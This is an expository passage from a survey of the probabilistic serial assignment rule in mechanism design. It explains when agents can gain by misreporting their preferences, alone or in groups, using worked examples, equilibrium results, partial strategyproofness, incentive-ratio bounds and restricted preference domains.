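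Aziz and colleagues originally contrasted PS with picking whole objects in turn, for which Bouveret and Lang had published a polynomial-time algorithm for any number of agents. In *Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (2016), Aziz and colleagues, including Bouveret and Lang, showed that this algorithm is wrong for three or more agents. In their example, agents 1, 2 and 3 pick one object each, and then agent 1 picks the last. Agents 1 and 3 rank the objects a, b, c, d, and agent 2 ranks them c, d, a, b. Agent 1 can get either a and d or b and c, and the better pair depends on its utilities. The same paper proves that finding the best response is NP-complete in general, but confirms the two-agent results on which the PS method relies. *Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (2019) gives a polynomial-time method for any fixed number of agents who pick in turn.

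### When every agent chooses its report

If all the agents are strategic, each agent's best report depends on what the others report. A pure Nash equilibrium is a combination of reports, one per agent, in which every report is a best response to the others. For lexicographic agents, it is a pure Nash equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth when n is at least m. In other cases, equilibria can be harder to reach.

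Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, in *Equilibria Under the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, show that agents who take turns switching to their best response may keep returning to the same reports. In their example with two agents and five houses, agent 1 truly ranks h2, h3, h5, h4, h1 and agent 2 ranks h5, h3, h4, h1, h2. Each agent values the houses at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst.

| Change | New report | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
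|---|---|---|---|
| Both start truthful | – | 6 | 7 |
| Agent 1 switches | h3, h4, h2, h1, h5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Agent 2 switches | h3, h4, h5, h1, h2 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent 1 switches | h3, h5, h2, h1, h4 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Agent 2 returns to the truth | h5, h3, h4, h1, h2 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Agent 1 switches | h3, h4, h2, h1, h5 | 7.5 | 6 |

The last line repeats the second, so the switching never ends.

Aziz and colleagues nevertheless state that a pure equilibrium always exists, for any number of agents and houses and any way of comparing lotteries. Their proof divides the houses into small pieces, which the agents eat in turn. In this game, each agent can work backwards from the last piece to find its best move. The proof then converts the order in which each agent eats the houses into a report.

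The conversion leaves a gap, because an agent in the bite-by-bite game can react to what the others do, while a submitted ranking is fixed. Suppose agent 1 ranks A, B, C, D and agent 2 ranks B, D, A, C. In the bite-by-bite equilibrium, agent 1 eats A and then C, and agent 2 eats B and then D. If agent 1 began with B, agent 2 would retaliate by eating some of A. But a report that starts with B, D commits agent 2 to eating D after B, so it cannot retaliate. Agent 1 can then report B, A, C, D and get all of A and half each of B and C, which it prefers to A and C. The general theorem may still be true, but this argument does not prove it.

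For two agents, the equilibrium mentioned earlier, which gives the truthful assignment, avoids the problem because each agent's report deters the other from deviating. The construction adds each agent's best remaining house to its report, followed directly by the other agent's best remaining house if the two differ. In the example, agent 1 reports A, B, C, D and agent 2 reports B, A, D, C. Neither agent can postpone its favourite without losing part of it, because the other agent ranks that house second.

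Aziz and colleagues prove that with more agents, computing an equilibrium is NP-hard and checking whether a given combination of reports is an equilibrium is coNP-complete. A single profitable lie is enough to show that a combination is not an equilibrium, but there is no known short proof that no such lie exists. Both proofs reuse the construction from the logic puzzle, but make the other agents' utilities fall so steeply that they always report truthfully, so the only difficulty is working out agent 1's best response.

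### Welfare, efficiency and envy in equilibrium

Aziz and colleagues also searched for every equilibrium in small problems, with up to four agents and four houses, and with five houses for two agents. They generated 1,000 samples for each size and each of six sources of rankings, two of which used real data on students' course choices. They drew utilities at random and scaled them so that every agent's utilities had the same sum. For four agents and four houses, the equilibria compare with truth-telling as follows:

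| Source of rankings | Lower total utility | Same | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 3.9% | 93.4% | 2.7% |
| Single-peaked | 3.3% | 92.2% | 4.4% |
| Mallows model | 4.3% | 93.0% | 2.7% |
| Urn model | 6.3% | 88.3% | 5.4% |
| Course choices, 2003 | 4.0% | 91.8% | 4.1% |
| Course choices, 2004 | 6.5% | 87.9% | 5.7% |

Every equilibrium changed total utility by less than 23%. Aziz and colleagues write that slightly more equilibria raise total utility than lower it. That is true for most of the sources with three houses, but with four houses, more equilibria lower it than raise it for four of the six sources. Every equilibrium also counts equally in the percentages, although agents may be more likely to reach some than others.

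The experiments compare equilibria with truth-telling. *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (2015) compares them with the highest total utility any assignment could give, and proves that this maximum is at most a constant times √n times the total utility in any pure equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that an agent can always move a house to the top of its report. If the house lasts until time t in equilibrium, moving it to the top would give the agent at least t/4 of it, so the agent's equilibrium utility must be at least the value of that share.

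Total utility can stay about the same while efficiency and fairness suffer. Ekici and Kesten (2016) show that an equilibrium with lies can be neither ordinally efficient nor envy-free under the true rankings. In their example, five agents compete for two houses, A and B, and may prefer no house to one they dislike:

- agents 1 and 2 prefer B to A
- agents 3 and 4 prefer A to B
- agent 5 wants only A

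If everyone is truthful, agent 1 gets 5/12 of B and none of A. If it puts A first, it gets 1/4 of A and 3/16 of B. Its total share rises from 5/12 to 7/16, so it benefits from lying if it values A at 14, B at 15, and no house at 0. Agent 1 then holds some of A and agent 3 holds some of B, although agent 1 prefers B and agent 3 prefers A. Agent 1 also envies agent 2, whose total share is also 7/16 but consists entirely of B, which both prefer. When the other four agents care overwhelmingly about their first choices, every pure equilibrium gives this assignment.

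Ekici and Kesten also prove a more favourable result for the one-house version. If each agent's report is a best response under all utilities that agree with its true ranking, the assignment is the same as under truth-telling. But such an equilibrium may not exist, and the result fails for the all-houses version. In the smallest case, agent 1 ranks the houses A, B, C and agent 2 ranks them B, C, A. If agent 1 reports B, A, C and agent 2 reports truthfully, their reports are best responses to each other under any such utilities, but the assignment differs from the one under truth-telling.

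### What an agent needs to know

An agent needs to know the other agents' reports, but not their utilities, to compute a best response. Knowing their true rankings is enough only if they report truthfully. Predicting an equilibrium among expected-utility agents generally requires knowing their utilities too.

If an agent guesses the other's report wrongly, a lie that would have helped can hurt. In the six-house case, suppose agent 2 protects itself by reporting h3, h1, h6, h2, h4, h5. If agent 1 is truthful, both agents get the same shares as before. But if agent 1 submits h3, h1, h4, h2, h5, h6, the report that was optimal against agent 2's true ranking, agent 1 gets only half of h1 and half of h2. Its lottery is then (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1/2, 0), which is stochastically dominated by the truthful lottery, (1, 1, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

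An agent can sometimes postpone a house safely without knowing the others' exact rankings. It only needs to know that they will be eating other houses until it has finished eating that one.

Without such knowledge, truth-telling remains the cautious choice. In the all-houses version, n agents need at least k/n units of time to finish any k houses, so a truthful agent's shares of its k best houses add up to at least k/n, whatever the others report.

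## How steep an agent's utilities must be for truth-telling to be optimal

An expected-utility agent who receives one house can gain by lying under PS only if it values some houses fairly similarly. How similar the values must be depends on the number of agents, the number of houses, and the number of identical copies of each house. Mennle and Seuken measure this with their concept of partial strategyproofness.

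### Partial strategyproofness

The measure uses a number r between 0 and 1. An agent's utilities are steep enough for r if, after subtracting the utility of its worst house from each, every house is worth at most r times the next better one. The subtraction doesn't change which lotteries the agent prefers, because the agent's shares sum to 1 whatever it reports. For example, utilities of 10, 7 and 4 become 6, 3 and 0. The second house is then worth half as much as the best, so these utilities are steep enough for r = 1/2 but not for r = 0.4.

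For given numbers of agents and houses, a rule is r-partially strategyproof if truth-telling is a best response for every agent whose utilities are steep enough for r, whatever the others report. All utilities are steep enough for r = 1, so a 1-partially strategyproof rule is strategyproof. Mennle and Seuken call the largest r for which a rule is r-partially strategyproof its degree of strategyproofness.

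In the three-agent example, agent 1 gains by swapping its two best houses if h2 is worth more than 3/4 as much as h1. The degree of PS for three agents and three houses therefore cannot be above 3/4. Showing that it is exactly 3/4 requires ruling out more tempting lies under all other combinations of reports. The definition covers infinitely many utility functions, but Mennle and Seuken prove that a finite test is enough. If p is the truthful lottery and q the lottery from a lie, with shares listed from the best house down, the test requires for every k that

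r·p1 + r²·p2 + … + r^k·pk ≥ r·q1 + r²·q2 + … + r^k·qk.

At r = 1 this is stochastic dominance. A smaller r gives less weight to lower-ranked houses. Agent 1's lie changes its lottery from (3/4, 0, 1/4) to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), so the inequality for k = 2 is (3/4)r ≥ (1/2)r + (1/3)r², which holds exactly when r is at most 3/4. Mennle and Seuken used a computer to apply the test to PS at several sizes:

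| Agents and houses | Degree of PS | Can every agent with less steep utilities gain under some reports? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3/4 | Yes |
| 4 and 4 | 1/2 | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | 1/2 | No |

Two examples establish the "yes" for four houses. In one of them:

- agent 1 ranks h1, h2, h3, h4
- agent 2 ranks h2, h3, h4, h1
- agent 3 ranks h3, h1, h2, h4
- agent 4 ranks h3, h2, h4, h1

A truthful agent 1 receives (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4), because agent 3 joins it at h1 at time 1/2. If agent 1 starts on h2 instead, it shares that house with agent 2 until time 1/2. No one has eaten any of h1 by then, so agents 1 and 3 eat half of it each, and agent 1 ends with (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). It gives up 1/4 of its best house for 1/2 of its second-best. This makes it better off if the second-best is worth more than half as much as the best.

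In the other example, agents 1 and 2 rank h1, h2, h3, h4, while agents 3 and 4 rank h1, h3, h4, h2. By swapping h2 and h3, agent 1 changes its lottery from (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4) to (1/4, 1/3, 1/3, 1/12). It loses 1/6 of h2 and gains 1/3 of h3, so agent 1 benefits from lying if h3 is worth more than half as much as h2.

An agent with evenly spaced utilities can therefore safely report truthfully with three houses but not with four. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the second-best house is worth 1/2 as much as the best, below the three-house threshold of 3/4. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is worth 2/3 as much, above the four-house threshold of 1/2.

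With five agents and five houses, the threshold is sufficient but no longer necessary. An agent with utilities of 7.99, 4, 2, 1 and 0 just misses the condition for r = 1/2, because 4 is slightly more than half of 7.99. Mennle and Seuken searched every combination of reports and found no profitable lie for this agent. However, the condition cannot be loosened for rules in general, because for any utilities that are not steep enough for r, they construct an r-partially strategyproof rule under which an agent with those utilities gains by lying.

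### Why PS has a positive degree

A rule has a degree above 0 exactly when it satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance, two of Mennle and Seuken's conditions on swaps of neighbouring houses. PS satisfies both and fails only lower invariance, which concerns the houses ranked below the swapped pair.

Swap monotonicity excludes, for example, a rule that gives agents their reported first choice with probability 1/3 and their reported second choice with probability 2/3. Under that rule, every agent would do better by listing its favourite object second.

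Hashimoto and colleagues show that PS is the only ordinally efficient and envy-free rule that satisfies upper invariance, which they call weak invariance. Every other such rule therefore has a degree of 0.

The proof that swap monotonicity and upper invariance are enough has two steps. The first shows that if a lie changes the agent's lottery, the agent gets less of the first house on which the two lotteries differ. The false ranking can be turned back into the true one by moving the best misplaced house up to its proper position, one swap at a time, then doing the same with the next best. By swap monotonicity, a swap that changes the lottery increases the share of the house that is moving up. By upper invariance, later swaps don't change that share, because they involve only worse houses. So the agent gets more of the first house whose share changes on the way back by telling the truth.

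The second step turns this into a threshold. With fixed numbers of agents and houses, there are finitely many combinations of reports, so there is a smallest non-zero amount, δ, by which changing a report can alter a share. A lie that changes the lottery therefore costs the agent at least δ of some house a and leaves its shares of all better houses unchanged. In the liar's best case, the truth would give it only δ of a and otherwise its worst house, while the lie gives it its next choice, b, for certain. Its gain is then u(b) − δ·u(a), which is not positive if b is worth at most δ times as much as a. The rule is therefore δ-partially strategyproof.

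This estimate of the degree is very conservative. One of the changes in the three-agent example is only 1/12, so δ is at most 1/12 at that size, whereas the actual degree is 3/4.

### The lexicographic limit

The first step of the proof shows that truth-telling is optimal for a lexicographic agent. Conversely, if a lie gives the agent more of the first house on which the lotteries differ, it also raises expected utility when the utilities are steep enough. So for fixed numbers of agents and houses, a rule has a degree above 0 exactly when it is lexicographically strategyproof.

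As r falls towards 0, the definition covers only agents for whom each house is worth a vanishing fraction of the next better one, so their choices come to match those of lexicographic agents. Any utilities that rank the houses strictly meet the definition for some r below 1. A rule that makes truth-telling optimal for the agents covered at every r below 1 is therefore fully strategyproof.

Under PS, truth-telling is therefore optimal for a range of agents with finite utilities, as well as for lexicographic agents. Convex strategyproofness guarantees only one suitable utility function for each ranking. However, the theorem does not give a single r that holds for all problem sizes, and the degree is lower with four houses than with three. In the all-houses version with more houses than agents, the degree is 0 because even lexicographic agents can gain by misreporting.

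### Many copies of each house

The thresholds above apply when every house is unique. But there are sometimes many identical copies, such as single rooms at a university or places at a school. Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, prove that truth-telling is a best response for an agent if there are enough copies of each type of house. How many are enough depends on the types of house and the agent's utility function, but not on how many other agents there are or what they report.

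The three-agent example shows how this happens. Suppose there are q copies of each house and q agents with each of the three rankings. If everyone is truthful, the houses run out at the same times as before, so agents who rank h1, h2, h3 still receive (3/4, 0, 1/4). If one of them reports h2, h1, h3, there are 2q + 1 agents eating h2, which runs out at time q/(2q + 1). The liar then shares the rest of h1 with 2q − 1 others. It ends up with

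- (q + 2)/(4q + 2) of h1
- q/(2q + 1) of h2
- q/(4q + 2) of h3

When q = 1, these are the shares from the original lie. The lie lowers the agent's share of h1 by (4q − 1)/(8q + 4) and raises its share of h2 by q/(2q + 1). With h3 again worth 0, the agent therefore gains from the lie only if h2 is worth more than 1 − 1/(4q) times as much as h1.

| Copies of each house | Increase in total share of h1 and h2 | Lie pays if h2 is worth more than this fraction of h1 | Change in expected utility with 7, 6, 0 |
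|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 3/4 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 1/20 | 7/8 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 1/44 | 19/20 | −0.30 |
| 25 | 1/204 | 99/100 | −0.46 |

An agent with utilities of 7, 6 and 0 gains from this lie when there is one copy of each house but loses when there are two. With many copies, one agent has little effect on when the houses run out, so the lie mostly exchanges a share of h1 for an equal share of h2 and hardly increases the agent's total share of the two.

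The theorem fixes the utility function first because no finite number of copies makes PS strategyproof for every utility function. However many copies there are, an agent in the example can still gain by lying if she values h1 and h2 closely enough. If h2 is worth 99% of h1, for instance, this lie helps her until there are 25 copies of each house. If the competitors report differently, it may take even more copies to make lying unhelpful.

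Mennle and Seuken's calculations also show that, with three or four types of house, the degree of PS rises as the number of copies grows, and they report that Daniel Abächerli proved in 2017 that it approaches 1. In *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026) describe Kojima and Manea's conclusion as "eventually exact", meaning that under PS a given agent's gain from lying disappears entirely once there are enough copies. Their own theorem, which covers a broader class of assignment problems, shows only that the gain shrinks towards zero in large markets.

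### How much a single liar can gain

Mennle and Seuken use the degree r to derive a limit on how much agents could gain by lying when their utilities are not steep enough, but the limit is useful only when r is close to 1. With utilities between 0 and 1, three houses and r = 3/4, the limit is about 1.27, even though no agent can gain more than 1.

*Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Wang, Wei and Zhang, 2020) proves that when there are no more houses than agents, the highest expected utility an agent can get by lying is at most 3/2 times what it gets by telling the truth. The bound holds for all utilities and all reports by the others, even if the liar knows those reports.

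The proof starts with the utilities that make lying most rewarding. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the agent's total shares of its best house, its two best, its three best and so on. A lie can therefore increase expected utility by at most the largest factor by which it increases any of these totals. In the three-agent example, only the total for the two best houses rises, by a factor of 10/9, so agent 1 can gain at most about 11% from that lie. The gain is closest to this limit when agent 1 values h1 and h2 almost equally and h3 at 0.

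In general, the worst case is an agent who values its k best houses almost equally and the rest at almost nothing. If it is truthful, its utility is essentially T, the time at which the last of the k houses runs out. If it lies, its utility is at most the time those houses last under its false report. They would last longest if the agent were absent, because removing an agent never makes a house run out sooner. The proof therefore compares T with how long the k houses could last without the agent.

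- **If T is below 1/2**, at least three agents are eating each house the truthful agent gets a share of when that house runs out, since two agents need at least half a unit of time to finish a house. Without the agent, at least two others remain. They can eat the share it would have eaten in at most half the time it spent on that share. The k houses therefore last at most 3T/2.
- **If T is at least 2/3**, the bound is immediate. A liar cannot eat more than one unit in total, and 1 is at most 3/2 times 2/3.
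- **If T is between 1/2 and 2/3**, the agent may share one of the houses with a single competitor, who would take longer to finish it alone. Either another agent soon comes to help finish it, or the liar has to split what remains with the competitor. Wang and colleagues show that the gain stays within the bound in both cases.

The restriction to no more houses than agents seems to matter only because it prevents anyone from eating more than one unit. The one-house version imposes the same limit when houses outnumber agents, so the argument appears to work there too.

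No smaller bound would work for all sizes. In Wang and colleagues' example, agents 1 and 2 rank n houses in the order h1 to hn, while the others rank h2 to hn first and h1 last. With ten agents, suppose agent 1 values its four best houses almost equally and the rest at almost nothing. If it is truthful, it shares h1 with agent 2 until time 1/2. By then h2, h3 and h4 are gone, so its utility is about 1/2. If it eats h2, h3 and h4 first, it gets 1/9 of each. Agent 2 has eaten only a third of h1 by then, so agent 1 can still get a third of that house. Its utility rises to about 2/3, which is 4/3 of what it gets by being truthful. For larger even n, with agent 1 valuing its n/2 − 1 best houses, the factor is 3(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which approaches 3/2 but never reaches it.

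The average gain is much smaller. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of rankings for each of several sizes, from 8 agents and 8 houses to 20 of each. The liar knew all the other reports and valued between two and six houses almost equally, the kind of utility function that most favours lying. Its best report raised its utility by only 2% to 6% on average. The gain increased with the number of agents and houses and decreased with the number of houses the liar wanted. These averages depend on every ranking being equally likely, and they can hide a few large gains among many cases with none. They are still more reassuring than the theorem, since a possible gain of nearly 50% would be a strong reason to lie.

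In the all-houses version, a liar can gain more. Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, prove that with n agents and any number of houses, the best possible bound on the factor is

2 − 1/2^(n−1).

This bound is 3/2 for two agents, 7/4 for three and close to 2 for ten. With two agents, three houses are enough to get arbitrarily close to it. By lying, agent 1 keeps all of its favourite house and adds half of its second choice, so its utility rises by nearly half if it values the two almost equally. Li and colleagues report that *Bounded incentives in manipulating the probabilistic serial rule*, the extended version of Wang and colleagues' paper, independently proved a slightly weaker bound of 2 for cases with more houses than agents.

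### Restricting the rankings

Limiting which rankings are possible can also make truth-telling optimal for every expected-utility agent. Liu (2018), in *Random Assignments on Sequentially Dichotomous Domains*, identifies sets of rankings on which PS is fully strategyproof when there are as many houses as agents.

Such a set is defined by a sequence of splits. The first split divides the houses into two groups, and each later split divides one of the existing groups in two, until every house is on its own. The set consists of all rankings in which the members of each group formed along the way are ranked consecutively. Liu calls it a sequentially dichotomous domain.

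One of Liu's examples has four cars. The first split separates the automatic cars, a and c, from the manual cars, b and d. Later splits separate a from c, because only a is an SUV, and b from d, because only b costs $20,000 or less. A buyer can prefer either side of each split, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rankings, such as a, c, b, d or d, b, a, c. The ranking a, b, c, d is not one of them, because it puts a manual car between the two automatic ones.

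Suppose an agent who ranks the cars a, c, b, d reports c, a, b, d instead. Agents who prefer automatic cars keep eating a and c until both are gone, and agents who prefer manual cars do the same with b and d. The number of agents eating automatic cars at any moment does not depend on which of the two each agent is eating, so the lie cannot change when those cars run out or the agent's total share of them. The lie also cannot raise the agent's share of a, because a is its favourite, so the truthful lottery dominates or equals the one from the lie.

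In the three-agent example, agent 1's lie works because agent 3 ranks h3, the house agent 1 wants least, between h2 and h1. No sequence of splits allows all three rankings.

With n houses, a sequentially dichotomous domain contains 2^(n−1) rankings, and Liu shows that adding even one more makes PS manipulable. There are just as many single-peaked rankings, but no rule on that domain can be strategyproof and ordinally efficient and also treat equals equally, so the structure of the set matters more than its size. Strategyproofness on a restricted set also protects only against misreports within that set, so the organiser has to reject all other rankings.

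*On Random Assignment Problems* (Liu, 2017) describes a stricter condition under which everyone agrees on a ranking of tiers, each containing one or two houses. In a tower with two flats per floor, for example, all tenants might prefer higher floors but disagree about which side is better. Suppose seven of ten tenants prefer the east flat on a given floor. Those seven each receive 1/7 of the east flat and 2/35 of the west flat, while the other three each receive 1/5 of the west flat. Everyone's total share of the floor is 1/5 whatever they report, so a tenant who lies about which side is better can only exchange some of the preferred flat for the other.

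These sets are very small. Ten flats on five floors allow 32 rankings out of more than 3.6 million, and even a sequentially dichotomous domain allows only 512. But Liu proves that if agents can move between any two allowed rankings by swapping houses ranked next to each other, without leaving the set, then a strategyproof, ordinally efficient and envy-free rule exists only if the set has this tier structure.

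An organiser may be able to bring about suitable rankings by how it describes the houses. Liu considers agents who judge houses lexicographically by a list of characteristics, in an order that the organiser chooses. PS is strategyproof if each characteristic divides the houses that match on all earlier characteristics into two kinds. This result depends on everyone accepting the organiser's order of importance. If the organiser puts floor before price, a tenant who cares more about price may have a ranking outside the set that the result covers.

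### Agents who do not know the others' reports

With no more houses than agents, truth-telling guarantees an agent shares of its k best houses that total at least k/n, and no lie can guarantee more. Suppose all the others report the agent's true ranking, and some report gives the agent a total share s of its k best houses. The others eat only those houses until they are gone, so each of them also gets at least s. The n agents therefore eat at least ns of the k houses, so s is at most k/n. With three agents and utilities of 7, 6 and 0 for h1, h2 and h3, truth-telling guarantees an expected utility of 13/3, or about 4.33. The lie h2, h1, h3 yields 4 when both competitors report h1, h2, h3, so it cannot guarantee more than 4.

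This argument concerns the worst case, which an agent may consider unlikely. But truth-telling is also best on average for an agent with no idea which houses are popular. Suppose its beliefs about the others' reports would stay the same if any houses exchanged names. PS does not depend on the names either, so the expected share of a house depends only on its position in the agent's report. By swap monotonicity, moving a house up never reduces its share, so higher positions give at least as large an expected share as lower ones. A truthful report puts the best house first, the second-best second and so on, so its expected lottery dominates or equals the one from any lie, whatever the agent's utilities.

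Suppose there are three agents and three houses, and the other two agents' rankings are independent and uniformly random. The agent has a 66% chance of receiving the house it lists first, 24% for the second and 11% for the third. With utilities of 7, 6 and 0, reporting truthfully gives an expected utility of 6.02, while swapping the top two houses gives 5.60. The same swap raises agent 1's expected utility in the three-agent example because agent 1 knows that both competitors want h2 first. The simulations that found lies that helped in nearly every large profile also assumed that the liar knew all the other reports.

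Real participants may have some of this knowledge but not use it well. Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 laboratory experiment by Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg, which found that people do not manipulate PS optimally. Overlooking profitable lies does the rule no harm, but people who misjudge their chances may also tell lies that lower their own utility and distort the assignment.

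## Agents who misreport together

Two agents may both gain by lying together even when neither could gain by lying alone. Schulman and Vazirani's theorem for single liars has an extension to groups. Schulman and Vazirani say that a group gains from a joint lie if no member gets a worse allocation and at least one gets a better one, while the agents outside the group keep their reports fixed. Under PS, a group S of lexicographic agents cannot gain if

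Σ r_i over all members i of S ≤ min q_j.

The group's total entitlement must therefore be no larger than the supply of the scarcest good. For a group of one, this is the same as the condition for one agent who misreports alone. Each of the three laboratories in the earlier example meets the condition alone, but any two are together entitled to at least 14 hours, more than the 10 that one machine offers.

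The definition of a gain leaves out side payments. An agent who accepts a worse lottery, for money or as a favour, may be able to help another agent even when the condition holds.

### Which groups the theorem covers

| Setting | Total per agent | Smallest supply | Largest group covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each house, one house per agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q copies of each house, one house per agent | 1 | q | q |
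| One copy of each house, fewer houses than agents | m/n | 1 | n/m, rounded down |
| One copy of each house, more houses than agents, all-houses version | m/n | 1 | None |

When every house is unique and each agent receives one, the theorem protects only against agents who misreport alone. It can cover larger groups when homes are scarcer. For example, if 12 applicants compete for 4 flats, each has a 1/3 chance of getting one, so the theorem covers groups of up to three.

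The theorem also covers larger groups when every object has several identical copies. If a university has 200 students and five buildings with 40 identical rooms each, no group of up to 40 lexicographic students can gain by misreporting together. The smallest supply of any type of room limits the group size, so if one room were unique, the theorem would again cover only single students.

### A pair that gains

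Suppose there are four agents and four houses:

- agents 1 and 2 rank A, B, C, D
- agents 3 and 4 rank B, C, D, A

If everyone is truthful, agents 1 and 2 finish A at time 1/2, and agents 3 and 4 finish B at the same time. All four then share C until time 3/4 and D until time 1. Agents 1 and 2 each receive (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4).

Now suppose agents 1 and 2 both report B, A, C, D. All four agents start on B and finish it at time 1/4. Agents 1 and 2 then share A while agents 3 and 4 share C, and both houses run out at time 3/4. All four share D until time 1. Agents 1 and 2 each receive (1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4), so each has exchanged a quarter of C for a quarter of B.

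The new lottery stochastically dominates the truthful one, so both agents gain, whether they are lexicographic or maximise expected utility. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each agent's expected utility rises from 1.75 to 2. If they value A and B almost equally and the other two houses at almost nothing, it rises by nearly half. Agents 3 and 4 are worse off, as each loses a quarter of B and gets a quarter of C instead.

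Neither agent can achieve this alone. If only agent 1 reports B, A, C, D, agent 2 keeps eating A while agent 1 eats B.

| Who reports B, A, C, D | Agent 1's lottery | Agent 2's lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4) |
| Agent 1 only | (1/3, 1/3, 1/12, 1/4) | (2/3, 0, 1/12, 1/4) |
| Both | (1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4) |

If agent 1 lies alone, its share of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so it is worse off under lexicographic preferences. By the theorem for single liars, any other lie that changes its lottery also makes it worse off. An expected-utility agent can gain from lying alone in this example only if its value for B is more than the average of its values for A and C.

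The table also shows that each agent has an incentive to break the agreement. If agent 1 misreports as agreed but agent 2 reports its true ranking, agent 2 gets 2/3 of A instead of 1/2, and agent 1 is worse off than if both had been truthful. Agents with lexicographic preferences therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, since each prefers to be truthful whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both misreport than if they both tell the truth.

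The same temptation to break the agreement exists in every group whose members each meet the condition under which an agent cannot gain by lying alone. The single-agent theorem holds whatever the others report, even if they lie as agreed. A lexicographic member who reports its true ranking instead is therefore never worse off, and it is better off if its lottery changes at all. Such groups need trust or a way to check each other's reports to keep the agreement.

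Expected-utility agents can find it easier to cooperate than lexicographic agents. In the example, agent 2 would rather keep the agreement than report truthfully if it values B more than two thirds of its value for A plus one third of its value for C.

### What the proof adds

A single liar gets less of the good it sacrifices, meaning the best good it postpones, because other agents keep eating it. In a group, members may sacrifice different goods, and one member's lie may compensate another for its loss. A member may even influence the outcome without sacrificing anything, by asking for a good that is still available only because the others lied.

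Schulman and Vazirani concentrate on one good so that they don't have to trace all these effects. Suppose a group gains, and let B be the sacrificed good that runs out first in the truthful run.

1. **Goods that run out before B do so no later in the lying run.** The argument from the single-agent proof still works, because no member sacrifices any of these goods.
2. **The members who sacrifice B get the same amounts of all the goods they prefer to B.** They cannot get more, because those goods last no longer than before. They cannot get less either, because then they would be worse off and would not take part.
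3. **Somebody else still eats B.** If every member receives only its favourite good when truthful, nobody can gain. Otherwise, the group takes less than its combined total of any one good, and the condition on supplies ensures that it cannot take all of B. If B runs out, agents outside the group must eat the rest.
4. **At least one member loses.** As with a single liar, the members who sacrifice B start on it later while the others keep eating, so together they get less of it. At least one of them therefore gets less of B and no more of anything better, which contradicts the assumption that nobody in the group loses.

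If B lasts until the end of the meal, the last step is immediate, as it was for a single liar.

The third step fails in this example. Agents 1 and 2 both put off eating A, and no one else eats it before time 3/4, so it is still available when they turn to it.

As with single liars, the proof gives a simple test that can show that some groups the theorem does not cover cannot gain by lying. If the members together do not receive the entire supply of any house when the procedure is run with their true rankings, no joint lie can help them as long as the others' reports stay the same. In the example, agents 1 and 4 pass this test, although their combined total is 2, because together they receive only half of each of A, B, C and D.

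### How large a group must be to gain

Schulman and Vazirani extend the smallest case for single liars to show that groups can gain when the condition fails. There are now 2ℓ agents and ℓ units of each good. Half the agents rank the goods A, B, C, and the other half rank them B, C, A. If the first half all report B, A, C, each of them receives (1, 1/2, 0) of A, B and C instead of (1, 0, 1/2). When ℓ is at least 2, each agent's total of 3/2 no longer exceeds the supply of each good, so a single liar cannot gain, but the group's total still exceeds it.

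The same lie also works when each agent receives only one house. Suppose there are six agents and two copies each of A, B and C. Three agents rank the houses A, B, C and the other three B, C, A. If the first three all report B, A, C, each of their lotteries over (A, B, C) changes from (2/3, 0, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0). The theorem rules out such gains for pairs, so three is the smallest group that can gain here.

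More generally, suppose there are m types of house with q copies each, and mq agents who each receive one house. The argument for Hurwitz's threshold also applies to a group of c liars, with their combined total c in place of a single liar's total. They can gain only if

c ≥ qm/(m − 1).

Groups of this size that exclude at least one agent can gain if their members rank A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. With five types of room and 40 copies of each, a group needs at least 50 students to gain, so groups of 41 to 49 cannot gain either, although the theorem does not cover them.

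With one copy of each house, the threshold is two agents for every m ≥ 3, so adding more agents and houses does not remove the problem.

### Other fair rules have the same weakness

Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof, but pairs of agents can also manipulate it by misreporting together. Zhang (2017), in *Essays on Matching Theory*, gives an example with three agents and three houses. Agents 1 and 2 rank the houses A, B, C, and agent 3 ranks them B, C, A. If agents 1 and 2 both report B, A, C, each one's probabilities of getting A, B and C change from (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) under both PS and random serial dictatorship.

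This weakness is hard to avoid. Bade (2016) proves in *Fairness and group-strategyproofness clash in assignment problems* that, with at least three agents and three houses, no rule satisfies group-strategyproofness, ex post efficiency and equal treatment of equals together. Bade calls a rule group-strategyproof if, whenever a group's joint misreport changes at least one member's lottery, at least one member gets a lottery that is dominated by the one they would get if the group told the truth.

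Bade's proof uses agents who all rank the houses A, B, C. Under random serial dictatorship with three agents, suppose agent 1 reports B, A, C and agent 2 reports A, C, B. Agent 1's chance of getting one of its two best houses rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and agent 2's chance of getting its best house rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Both gain under some utilities but not all. Agent 1 loses any chance of getting A, so it would refuse to join the misreport if its preferences were lexicographic.

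*Efficient and fair assignment mechanisms are strongly group manipulable* (Zhang, 2019) proves a stronger result, which also applies to lexicographic agents. It adds two fairness requirements to Bade's efficiency and equal-treatment conditions. Agents must receive equal total shares, and if they all rank the same houses at the top in the same order, each must receive an equal share of each of those houses. Under any rule that meets these conditions, including PS and random serial dictatorship, some group can lie so that every member gets a lottery that dominates the one they would get by reporting truthfully.

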